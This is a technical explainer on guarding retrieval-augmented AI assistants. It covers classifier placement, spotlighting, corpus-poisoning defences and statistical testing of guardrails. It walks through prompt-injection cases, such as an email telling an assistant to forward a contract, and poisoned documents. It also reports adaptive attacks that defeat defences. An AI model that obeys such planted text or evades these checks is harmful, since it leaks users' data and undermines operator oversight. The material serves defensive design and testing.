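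A groundedness check could still catch some harm by accident. If the model adds dangerous details from its own knowledge, as An and colleagues observed, the documents will not support them. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in answers based on warning pages were often missing from those pages. Neither team tested whether a groundedness check would have flagged those answers. The check might also flag refusals, because they do not address the question as asked, so an operator who tries this should test how it treats them.

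### Classifiers that judge the answer together with its input

When an answer's meaning depends on the text that prompted it, a classifier that reads only the answer cannot determine whether it is harmful. For example, "Yes, the second method in that document will work" could be about removing a stain or making a poison.

Anthropic's own safeguards had a version of this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with separate input and output classifiers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about harmful and permitted content. In later tests, attackers got past the output classifier with answers that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the growing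 answer together, in batches, as the model writes.

The researchers paid outside testers to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They measured refusal rates on real user traffic and compute use relative to the first system.

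| System | Vulnerabilities found | Computing cost | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the earlier system's rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only two vulnerabilities in it. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The three later systems, which all read the input and output together, had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. An advantage that large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The researchers also changed the underlying models, the rewards and some of the questions between rounds,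 so the difference may not be due to the classifiers alone. All of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The final system uses less compute because it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A small "linear probe" first reads the answering model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

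Cunningham and colleagues report no test in which harmful material arrived in a retrieved document. Their testers wrote the prompts themselves, which an attacker who poisons a corpus does not do. The classifiers also covered only weapons-related harm, so there is no reason to expect them to flag a false leave allowance or an ordinary planted instruction.

The design could still suit retrieval, because an exchange classifier can interpret an answer that refers to retrieved documents if the operator includes them in its input. With a probe, the operator cannot leave the documents out by mistake, because the activations it reads already reflect the whole prompt. But access to the documents does not guarantee better classification, as She and colleagues found with output classifiers. An operator would need to test either design on retrieved text before relying on it.

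### When the output check comes too late

An output classifier can block an answer, but it cannot undo an action. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. If the model obeys, the events happen in this order:

1. The model reads the messages, including the planted instruction.
2. It calls the email tool, and the contract leaves the company.
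3. It writes an accurate, polite summary of the inbox.
4. The output classifier reads the summary and labels it safe.

The classifier's label is correct, because nothing in the summary is harmful. If the summary had mentioned the contract and the classifier had blocked the summary, the contract would still be gone, and the employee would have lost the only sign that something had happened.

The documentation for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, shows how this can arise in an ordinary set-up. Output guardrails run only after the agent has produced its output, and only for the last agent in a workflow, so they do not check what earlier agents pass along. Tool guardrails can inspect each call before the tool runs and reject it. In the email example, only a check like this would act between the first and second steps.

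A check on the user's message can also finish too late if it runs alongside the model to save time. OpenAI advises developers to make the model wait for the check when the cost or risk of starting is too high. For sensitive actions, the toolkit can pause until a person approves the call, as OpenAI's example does before cancelling a customer's order. Approval works only if the person can recognise a bad call. They may notice a request to forward a contract to an unknown address but miss one that sends it to a plausible supplier. Restricting which tools the model can use would avoid relying on that judgement for every call.

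A classifier that checks a plain-text answer while the model is writing it can stop the rest, but the user may already have read the beginning. An operator can avoid this by holding back the whole answer until the check has finished, but the user then waits longer.

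## How should guardrails be arranged in a system that retrieves documents?

An operator can place a control when a document is written, indexed or retrieved, and when the model reads it, answers or acts. No single control covers all three situations that call for different defences. The table lists the controls in the order that text reaches them. Its entries are judgements based on how each control works, not measurements.

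| Control | Planted or altered document | Harmful request, genuine documents | Harmless documents that change the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit who can write, record sources | Keeps many out | No help | No help |
| Screen at indexing | Catches some | Can restrict dangerous subjects | No help |
| Check the user's message | No help | Catches plainly harmful requests | Catches plainly harmful requests |
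| Enforce the user's access rights | Limits what it can expose | Blocks restricted pages | No help |
| Screen retrieved chunks | Catches some | Catches some dangerous passages | No help |
| Mark documents as data | Helps against instructions | No help | Unknown |
| Check the answer | Catches visibly harmful answers | Catches many | Catches many |
| Limit tools | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

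### Before anybody asks a question

Keeping a hostile document out of the corpus usually takes less work than recognising it later. For the leave assistant, the company could let only the personnel department write to the policy folder and have a second person approve each change. This takes staff time and delays updates, so it suits a few hundred policies much better than an inbox. It fails if an attacker takes over an approved account, or if an employee pastes in text from outside without reading it.

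The software should also record where each document came from, who wrote and approved it, and when it last changed. Then later checks can treat a customer's email more strictly than a personnel policy, and the operator can remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. The operator also has to delete any cached answers based on that source. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues point out in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, that a cached answer survives after its source document is deleted.

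Provenance doesn't show whether a document is true. An insider with valid access could change the leave allowance from 5 days to 15, and the provenance record would look normal. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate system, RAGShield, built to catch this kind of edit. It extracts numerical claims and compares them with several sources and with a calendar of expected updates. Its developers found that changing one number hardly alters the vector that represents a document's meaning, so a check based on similarity of meaning will miss the edit. Anyone who compared the old and new text would see the change immediately.

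The next step is to screen pages at indexing. If a content classifier flags a page, the operator can redact it or restrict access to it instead of deleting it. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications using Amazon Bedrock* describes both options for private data, which can be redacted before storage or kept and controlled by role. The same choice exists for dangerous subjects. A chemical company can store the label "toxic synthesis" with a page and show the page only to the staff who need it. Redaction is safer if the access controls later fail, but it removes the information for everyone.

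### Retrieval with the user's own rights

The retriever should search only the documents that the user has permission to open. A planted instruction can then expose only what the user could already see, and a user looking for dangerous details can't reach a restricted manual through the assistant. This permission filter should run before the retriever picks its five best matches, because otherwise forbidden documents take up places that permitted ones could have filled.

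Most of the effort goes into keeping permissions up to date. The search software has to identify the user and get current permissions from every system that supplied documents. The control fails when the assistant searches through a single service account with broad access, or when the permissions were copied at indexing and haven't been refreshed. It also doesn't stop a user who has legitimate access and means harm.

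### NeMo Guardrails as a worked example

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails calls each check a rail. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, a message passes through up to five stages:

1. Input rails accept, alter or reject the user's message.
2. Retrieval rails validate, filter or transform the retrieved text before it enters the prompt.
3. Dialog rails steer the conversation, for example by keeping the leave assistant on personnel matters.
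4. Execution rails govern which tools can run and check what goes into and comes out of them.
5. Output rails accept, alter or reject the answer.

The sequence starts with the user's message, so the surrounding system has to control the writing and indexing of documents, and usually access rights too.

NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* project page explains that a retrieval rail can reject or change a chunk, so retrieval rails are the right place in NeMo to screen documents. The ready-made checks for retrieval cover much less than those for input and output. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* describes one that operators can turn on to detect or mask personal data, such as names and card numbers, in retrieved chunks. It protects privacy, but it would pass a planted instruction that contained no personal data. NVIDIA doesn't mark content safety or jailbreak protection as a use of retrieval rails, so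 an operator who wants to screen documents for either will probably have to write the check.

| Stage | Ready-made checks | What the operator is likely to write |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Harmful content, jailbreaks, off-topic requests, personal data | Company-specific rules |
| Retrieval | Personal data | Injection detection, content classification, rules based on provenance |
| Dialog | Topic control | Conversation flows |
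| Execution | Some protections for agents | Limits for the company's own tools |
| Output | Harmful content, fact checks, personal data | Checks that read the answer with its documents |

Writing the missing rail is a small job. NeMo stores what it retrieves in a variable named `$relevant_chunks`, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Actions*. A custom rail could run a classifier on each chunk and discard any that fail. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide to running NeMo on Red Hat's platform, gives an example of a custom check: a short Python function that rejects messages over 100 words. A chunk screen would have the same structure but call a classifier instead of counting words. Choosing the classifier and its threshold is harder than writing the code.

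Operators can also bypass the retrieval stage by accident. If an application does its own search and sends NVIDIA's NeMo a finished prompt, the retrieval rails have no separate chunks to check. For such applications, Red Hat suggests sending retrieved text or tool results to a separate endpoint, which runs the configured checks without generating an answer. But Red Hat's first example checks only for personal data and a few patterns such as "password", so it would mark a planted instruction containing neither as "success".

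The self-check rails, in which a language model judges the text, have a similar limit. In Red Hat's example, the prompt for the input check contains only the user's message, and the prompt for the output check adds only the answer, so neither includes the retrieved documents. NVIDIA, in an older edition of its *Guardrail Catalog*, tells developers to treat its example prompts as a starting point and to evaluate them before production.

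### Separate labels, one label or both

An operator can classify the message and each chunk separately, classify the assembled prompt as a whole, or do both and combine the labels.

| | Message and chunks separately | Whole prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed with five chunks | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Shows which chunk to drop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Harm that appears only when the parts come together | One bad chunk among several good ones | More false alarms, and a rule to maintain |

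Labeling each part of the prompt separately is the better starting point, because content classifiers miss more harm in long text. But separate labels can miss an instruction that software cut in two when it split the document, or a vague question that becomes dangerous only beside a particular page. Labeling the whole prompt as well gives a second chance to catch those cases.

The combined rule should treat the labels unequally. If the classifier finds the message unsafe, a "safe" label for the whole prompt should not overturn that, because harmless documents tend to push labels towards "safe". An unsafe chunk is a reason to remove the chunk, not to refuse an innocent question. If every part passes and only the whole prompt gets an unsafe label, the software can't tell a real combination from a false alarm, so a person should decide. In pseudocode:

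```
if check(message) is unsafe:
    refuse
    stop

chunks = search(message, documents this user may open)
for each chunk in chunks:
    if injection_detector(chunk) is unsafe:
        drop the chunk and log it
    else if content_classifier(chunk) is unsafe
            and this user has no approved need for it:
        drop the chunk and log it

if no chunks remain:
    if the question depends on company documents:
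        send to a person
    else:
        answer without documents, and say so
else if check(message + remaining chunks) is unsafe:
    send to a person
else:
    answer from the remaining chunks,
    and say so if the screen dropped any
```

Every answer then goes through the output check. The rule follows from the published results on each kind of classifier, but there seems to be no public test of the whole combination.

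Screening retrieved documents may remove the only chunk that answers a question, such as one about a carry-over limit, so the prompt should tell the model to say when it can't find something instead of guessing.

Because the response is graduated, most false alarms do little harm. Suppose each of the seven labels has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent. Then 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of harmless questions trigger at least one false alarm. The system refuses only 1% of harmless questions and sends about 1% to a person, while the other questions that trigger an alarm just lose a chunk. Even so, a service that gets a million questions a month would have about 10,000 cases to review. A public service could instead answer those questions without documents or tools, since they already passed when checked on their own.

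### Marking documents as data

Some hostile chunks will pass the screen, so the prompt should show the model which text is untrusted. Spotlighting is a family of methods for doing this. *RAISED* describes the simplest version, in which the developer chooses a pair of marks and adds a note to the system prompt saying that text between them is tool output and that the model must not follow instructions inside it. Software then wraps each new tool response in the marks. This needs no training and no second model. For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant, the organisers used a stronger version. They gave the marks a random ending and replaced the spaces in the text with a short random string, so the signal ran through the whole passage, not just its edges.

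Microsoft reports that spotlighting cut the success rate of indirect prompt injection from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with GPT-family models, without hurting task performance. This early result comes from a March 2024 paper by the researchers who developed the method.

Later tests by others were less encouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) first tested spotlighting and similar prompt-based defences against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, and found attack success rates as low as 1%, in line with Microsoft's figure. Far more attacks succeeded when an automated search adapted them to the defence. Human testers also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. People can therefore get past both defences, though without the number of attempts, the counts don't show which is stronger.

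*CounterSteer* (2026) includes a test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In banking tasks, the hardest set for every defence in the study, attacks succeeded 85% of the time without a defence, 69% with spotlighting and 46% with PIGuard screening. These tasks are hard because the user asks the assistant to act on what a document says, for instance by paying a bill, so a hostile payment detail can look like ordinary data. *PARSE* (2026) argues more generally that marks help against obvious injections but give the model no signal when the hostile text resembles normal document content. If the marked text gives a false leave allowance, for example, the model has no other figure to report.

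Spotlighting adds so little overhead that an operator has few reasons to leave it out. But the model can still follow instructions in the text it marks, so using it doesn't justify relaxing any other control.

### The answer and the tools

The output check is the last check on text, and it is the main protection when harmless documents make the model more likely to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It adds a delay and some false alarms, and it will pass a false answer that looks harmless.

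Unlike the classifiers, tool limits don't depend on recognising bad text. If the leave assistant has no way to send email, a planted instruction to forward a contract will fail, however well the attacker disguised it. An assistant that does need email could lose the ability to send while text from outsiders is in its prompt. This is less convenient for the employee, who then has to send the message herself or approve it.

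Limits on tools are weakest where the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. Blocking payments would make a bill-paying assistant useless, so the limit has to apply to the details of each payment, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user has already saved. NeMo's execution rails can check those details before a tool runs. Red Hat also lets operators attach rails to a gateway that agents' tool calls pass through, so one set of rules applies to every tool behind it.

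### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of hostile documents. Out of 1,000, the first misses 200. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 20% of those 200, so 40 get past both, or 4% of the total. If both checks miss the same documents, all 200 get through and the second check adds nothing. An operator who doesn't know how the errors overlap can say only that the combined miss rate is at most 20%.

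Even a small shared blind spot can greatly increase the share of documents that get past both checks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 documents make plain false claims, which neither check can recognise, and each check also misses 100 of the remaining 900. If the errors on the 900 are independent, about 11 of them get past both checks (900 × 1/9 × 1/9). The total is then 111, or 11%, nearly three times the 4% found by multiplying the two miss rates. An injection detector and a content classifier share roughly this blind spot, since neither looks for false claims.

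False alarms add up across classifiers as they do across chunks. *LLMail-Inject* set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, and in one configuration an attack had to get past every defence at once. If three classifiers each flagged exactly 5% of harmless emails, a system that blocks an email when any of them flags it could block up to 15% of harmless emails.

The multiplication is also valid only if nobody is choosing documents to evade the checks. An attacker who knows how the first check works can send only documents that it misses, so its miss rate on that attacker's documents may be close to 100%.

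### A layered defence against false answers

Mohanty and colleagues built a system in which exactly this happened. TriShieldRAG has three stages:

1. **At indexing,** software scores each document for repetition, suspicious patterns and distance from the rest of the corpus, and blocks it if the combined score reaches 0.5.
2. **After retrieval,** it computes a trust score for each document and drops those below 0.35. The score is 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency with the other retrieved documents + 0.20 × relevance.
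3. **At the answer,** three models from different companies answer from the same documents. The system accepts an answer that at least two share. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

The last stage needs three model calls for each question, or six if the models disagree.

The researchers used 100 factual questions for each collection and five poisoned documents per question, taken from an earlier attack study. They tested two attackers, one who knew nothing of the defence and one who knew how the first stage worked and changed only the documents' formatting, not their false claims. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

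| Questions | Attacker | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Unaware | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Aware | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Unaware | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Aware | 86% | 85% |

All the aware attacker's documents passed the first stage, which had produced nearly all of the defence's earlier success. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the system gives no measurable protection against such an attacker. This slightly understates the defence, because the change in formatting also made the attack weaker against an undefended system, where a sensible attacker would use the stronger version. The defence therefore lowers the success rate of the best available attack from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions, and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. These gains are still small, given that the defence requires three to six times as many model calls.

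The later stages failed because they all relied on the same retrieved documents, so using models from three companies didn't make their errors independent. In another test, which fixed the number of poisoned documents among the five retrieved, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one, 42% with two and 99% with five. With all five poisoned, the models' average agreement was 0.96, higher than with none poisoned.

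The experiment also helped the second stage by labelling the planted documents as poisoned, which lowered their provenance score. A real operator would not have that label, because an attacker would not supply it. Mohanty and colleagues now prefer a different design, RobustRAG, in which a model answers from each passage separately and software then combines the answers. One bad document can corrupt only one of those separate answers.

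### Two ways of comparing documents

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, test each document by removing it. The model first answers from all k documents, then once more without each of them. Let s_i be the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document i, and let ΔH_i be the fall in the model's uncertainty when document i is gone. The document's score is:

A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH_i)

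The software removes the document with the highest score before the final answer. With five documents, this takes six model calls instead of one, though some can run at the same time. The researchers also trained the retriever to rank poisoned text lower, but some attacks still worked when this was the only defense.

In tests on Natural Questions, removing documents brought the attack success rate to zero in every defended run. But the attacks succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time without a defence. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, and the researchers ran each condition once. Zero successes is consistent with a true rate as high as almost 9% for 33 questions and 1.6% for 190.

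The method has two weaknesses that matter for company documents, both of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. If two planted documents make the same false claim, removing either one barely changes the answer, so neither gets a high score. If only one genuine page gives the carry-over limit, removing it changes the answer completely, so the software may discard the page the employee needs.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of similar documents, on the assumption that planted documents pushing the same claim resemble each other more than independent sources do. The software retrieves ten documents rather than five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest by meaning. Among clusters of at least three documents, it deletes the one that scores highest on a combination of size, compactness and relevance to the question. This method needs no extra calls to a language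 model.

The average success rate over six models ranged from 0.8% to 16.2% across three attacks and three sets of questions. With Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, one attack's success rate fell from 77% to 6%. It fell only to 23% when the attacker used feedback from the defence to make the planted documents less alike. A cluster needs at least three members, so one or two planted documents can go undetected. The method also misclassifies correct documents that agree with each other as an attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

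TriShieldRAG treats agreement with other documents as a reason to trust a document more, while GuardRAG treats a group of documents that agree too closely as suspicious. Close agreement is normal in a company that repeats its leave policy in a handbook, a wiki and an email to new staff, but an attacker can also produce it. Provenance can help distinguish these cases by showing whether the documents come from different trusted authors or all arrived last week from one account.

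All three defences mainly target false answers, and their developers measured success by whether the model gave the attacker's wrong answer to a factual question. Those results don't transfer directly to safety classification. An injected instruction can work from a single document without contradicting anything, and Kumar and colleagues exclude such attacks. A genuine encyclopaedia article on explosives may agree with every other source. These methods could be used alongside the chunk screen to catch false claims it misses, but only where the corpus holds several independent sources for a fact. If only one page states the leave allowance, there is nothing to compare it with, and the main protection is control over who can edit that page.

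## How can an operator test whether retrieved content is covered?

An operator can misconfigure any of these guardrails without noticing, because a guardrail that never receives the retrieved documents produces the same log, with no alerts, as one that checks them and finds nothing. An operator can first test whether each guardrail receives the retrieved text, which requires no harmful material. Testing how well the guardrail classifies that text takes much more work.

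### A marker on every route into the prompt

Antivirus testers solved a similar problem in the early 1990s with the EICAR test file, a harmless string of 68 characters that most antivirus products flag. A helpdesk operator could read it out over the telephone for a user to type in and check that the software was working. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, detecting the file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", not that it is configured properly or would catch a real virus.

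A marker phrase can do the same job for a guardrail:

1. List every route by which text reaches the prompt, such as policy folders, email, uploads, web pages and tool results.
2. Write a test document for each route about an invented subject, so that a question on that subject will retrieve it. Put a different nonsense phrase in each document.
3. Set every guardrail to flag the phrases and, where possible, to record the detection without blocking. If one guardrail blocks the request, the later ones never receive it.
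4. Type one of the phrases into the user's message. If the input check doesn't flag it, the filter isn't working, and its silence about the documents would mean nothing.
5. Ask about each test document, and save the assembled prompt along with every guardrail's log.

The saved prompt matters because a guardrail can't flag a document that the retriever failed to find.

| Marker in the prompt? | Did the guardrail flag it? | Meaning |
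|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The guardrail read the text |
| Yes | No | Coverage gap for this guardrail |
| No | Yes | The guardrail read the text, and something removed it before the prompt |
| No | No | No result: check the retriever and repeat |

Many products can flag a chosen phrase. An AWS Bedrock guardrail, for example, can apply word filters to prompts and responses. But a word filter may check text that another filter in the same guardrail skips, as Bedrock's prompt-attack filter skips untagged prompts on the older interface. The operator therefore needs a separate marker for each trained classifier, consisting of a harmless sentence that the classifier already flags when it receives only that sentence.

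Long test documents need markers at the beginning, middle and end, because a marker in the first line would not reveal that the classifier had cut off the rest. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guardrails, points out that the maximum input length of a guardrail's model limits how long a prompt it can handle. Some retrieval settings also add text after the search. With hierarchical chunking, AWS's managed knowledge bases search small "child" chunks but return the larger "parent" chunk that contains them. A marker in the parent, outside the matching child, shows whether the guardrail checks everything the model receives.

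The test can also settle questions that documentation leaves open. AWS warns that guardrails don't cover retrieved references, but its guide to querying managed knowledge bases describes filters that block harmful content "in model inputs and responses". A developer could read this as including retrieved chunks, since they are part of the model's input. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Integration* describes a question-answering bot that applies guardrails before it processes the user's input, while the model generates a response, and after the response. The bot logs the guardrail's verdicts, so an operator could plant a marker in a document and see at which of the three points the guardrail detects it.

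After the test, the operator should delete the documents and turn off the marker rule. A marker should never exempt text from other checks. A virus writer once began a virus with the EICAR string, and many products labelled the virus as the harmless test file.

### A paired test of judgement

A guardrail that passes the marker test may still be poor at recognising harm. The operator can measure this by running the same questions and changing only the documents, using the four conditions of the benchmark by Indira Saravanan and Fraser: no documents, random documents, on-topic documents, and documents known to contain the problem. The test needs harmless questions as well as harmful ones, because planted instructions usually reach users who asked for nothing harmful.

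The problem documents should come from an established benchmark, so that nobody has to write new harmful material. The full version of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark has 987 harmful questions, but 304 of them are about explosives, so an overall score would mostly reflect a few subjects. The balanced version is smaller and spreads its questions more evenly across subjects. For planted instructions, an operator could use BIPIA or AgentDojo, the public datasets in Liu's study of injection detectors.

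The operator should run these tests in a closed copy of the system, with its own index and no connection to real accounts. Dummy tools can record the model's tool calls without sending emails or making payments.

It helps to test the problem documents both by putting them directly into the prompt and by having the retriever find them. The first result depends only on the guardrails and the model. The second is closer to real use, but a run may look safe only because the retriever missed the document. The random documents should be about as long as the on-topic ones. She and her colleagues drew five random sets for each question, which also shows how much the result depends on the draw.

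For each run, the operator records the input label, a label for every chunk, the answer, any tool calls and the output label. AWS's command for applying a guardrail to a separate piece of text can produce the chunk labels. The command requires the guardrail's version, which the operator should also record. If a guardrail blocks a request during the test, the operator can't see what the later stages would have done. Every stage should therefore run regardless of the labels, and the operator can work out afterwards what the live system would have blocked.

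Suppose the employee's question about leave retrieves four genuine chunks and one with a planted instruction. The final answer alone wouldn't distinguish these cases:

| Input label | Label for the hostile chunk | What the model does | Output label | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Never receives the chunk, answers correctly | Safe | Nowhere |
| Safe | Unsafe | Receives the chunk and obeys it | Safe | The software ignored the chunk label, and the later stages failed |
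| Safe | Safe | Obeys the instruction | Unsafe | The chunk screen and the model, but the output check caught it |
| Safe | Safe | Ignores the instruction, answers correctly | Safe | The chunk screen, though the user sees a good answer |

The last case is the easiest to miss because the system gave a good answer. It did so only because this model resisted this instruction, and a new model might not. With separate records, the operator can also measure how often two guardrails miss the same document instead of assuming that their errors are independent.

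To test the output classifier, the operator should also run it on the same saved answer with and without the documents, as in the experiment by She and colleagues. If the answer changes along with the documents, the operator can't tell whether the answer or the documents changed the label. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, likewise scores 18 guardrails separately on prompts, reasoning and final responses.

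### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an input classifier labels 1,000 harmful questions, first alone and then with on-topic documents. The counts below are invented, but they roughly match the average flip rate and share of negative flips that She et al. found for input classifiers.

| | Caught with documents | Missed with documents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caught without documents | 722 | 78 | 800 |
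| Missed without documents | 31 | 169 | 200 |
| Total | 753 | 247 | 1,000 |

There are 109 flips, of which 78 are negative and 31 positive. Misses rise from 200 to 247, a net rise of 4.7 percentage points. Let b be the number of negative flips, c the number of positive flips and n the number of questions. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample of questions to another, is:

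SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(109 − 2.2) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0103

The 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 2.7 to 6.7 points. The documents almost certainly made this classifier worse at catching harmful questions, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

Using the same questions in both conditions makes the interval narrower. If the operator had used a different set of 1,000 questions for each condition and found the same two miss rates, the interval would have been about 1.1 to 8.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating differences question by question and publishing them with their standard errors.

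An operator can also work out the sample size in advance. With a flip rate f, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net rise d is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

At a flip rate of 10.9%, detecting a rise of 2 points takes about 2,100 questions. The 346 questions in the balanced benchmark would be enough only to detect a rise of about 5 points or more. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which has a different design, used 300 items from one benchmark to have at least an 85% chance of detecting a 5% flip effect.

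These calculations assume that every question is independent, but paraphrases of the same question are not, and neither are repeated runs of it. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, reports that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones. If that were true of the 1,000 questions above, the interval would run from −1.4 to 10.8 points, and the operator could no longer say whether the documents did any harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. An operator can do the same by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each together, and recalculating the difference several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

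### When a test finds no misses

A guardrail that misses nothing in 300 tests may still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%. When an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% interval is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this calculation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A statistics page from the University of York uses a stricter exact method, which leaves a 2.5% chance beyond the upper limit instead of 5% and gives about 1.2% for 300 tests.

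Finding no misses in a small category doesn't rule out a high miss rate. No category in the balanced benchmark has more than 20 questions, and finding no misses in 20 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 14%. The biological weapons category has only five questions, so a perfect score there is consistent with a miss rate of 45%. Similar test cases also weaken the evidence. A test set of 300 planted instructions that are all small variations on ten originals may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

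### Why false positives belong beside detection

A detection rate can be misleading without the false positive rate, because a guardrail that flags everything detects every harmful question. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a new version of its guardrail raises detection from 85% to 95% while false positives rise from 2% to 12%. The new version catches about one more harmful question a day and blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones. The detection rate alone would make this look like a clear improvement.

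*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measures how often harmful content gets through, how often harmless prompts are wrongly rejected, and how much delay the guardrails add. Combining such measures into one score can hide an important weakness. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, averaged two measures of attack success with delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard had the best combined score even though one of the attack measures suggested gaps in its detection.

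The harmless test items should include ordinary chunks from the operator's own corpus, particularly manuals, policies and anything about security. An operator should also report how many harmless questions the whole system blocked, since false alarms add up.

### Why one automated judge is not enough

When a test produces thousands of answers, another language model usually judges which ones were harmful. This judge needs to be different from the classifier used as the output filter. If Llama Guard 3 did both jobs in the same way, it would label every answer it had let through as safe, and the test would report no misses.

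Even a separate judge has its own blind spots. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges and found only moderate agreement between most pairs. They recommend choosing judges that match the harms of the particular application, using several where possible, and adding human oversight. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabeled a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine sources this way, with several language models verifying labels and people adjudicating.

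People should check a random sample of all the answers, including those that every judge called safe, since a sample of disagreements alone can't reveal harm that all the judges missed. The sample also allows a correction. Let q be the share of answers the judge flags, s the share of harmful answers it catches and a the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The estimated share of harmful answers is:

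r = (q − a) / (s − a)

If a judge flags 8% of answers, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, the estimated share of harmful answers is 4/76, or about 5.3%. If it flagged only 4% of answers, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone could explain every flag. When harmful answers are rare, an operator needs to know the judge's false positive rate precisely, and a sample of 100 human-labeled answers may be too small to measure it.

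### What a fixed test set leaves out

A fixed test set doesn't account for attackers who see what fails and try something else. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. On average, the models missed about 7% of the unsafe prompts and flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones when the prompts were unaltered. One very small alteration, which the researchers optimised against the models, raised the average miss rate to 44.5%, and an operator who tested only the original prompts would not have discovered this weakness.

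The models that held up best on altered unsafe prompts generally did worse on altered safe ones, so some of their apparent strength may have come from treating unusual text as unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez warn that their good results don't prove robustness, since a test on 100 blatant prompts can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model has none. They tested user prompts and did not study retrieval, so their percentages don't estimate how well a classifier would screen documents.

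Another weakness of public test sets is that developers may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The best model scored 85.3%, with an interval of 83.4% to 87.1%, but Young found a substantial gap in every model between prompts from public benchmarks and new attacks. The narrow interval reflects only the number of prompts and doesn't account for differences between the test set and what attackers will send.

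An operator can keep a private test set that no developer has trained on and hire outside testers to attack the closed copy of the system. The report should list the testers' results on a separate line, with the number of attempts they made.

### When to test again

Any part of the system that changes can make an old result invalid, even if nobody touches the guardrail.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
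|---|---|---|
| New source in the corpus | Its text may take a route that no guardrail reads, or trigger more false alarms | Marker test, false positives on the new documents |
| Retriever, chunk size or number of chunks | The classifiers receive different text | Marker test, paired test |
| Prompt template | Tags and the order of the parts affect what a guardrail reads and how well | Marker test, paired test |
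| Answering model | It may obey or refuse differently, and its style of answer affects the output classifier | Paired test |
| Classifier version, prompt or threshold | Both error rates may change | Both tests |

An operator can easily overlook the number of chunks. For Llama Guard 3, She and colleagues found that adding chunks hardly changed the flip rate for questions. But the share of flips that turned a correct judgment into an error rose from 50.4% with one chunk to 75.1% with ten, or about three errors for every correction.

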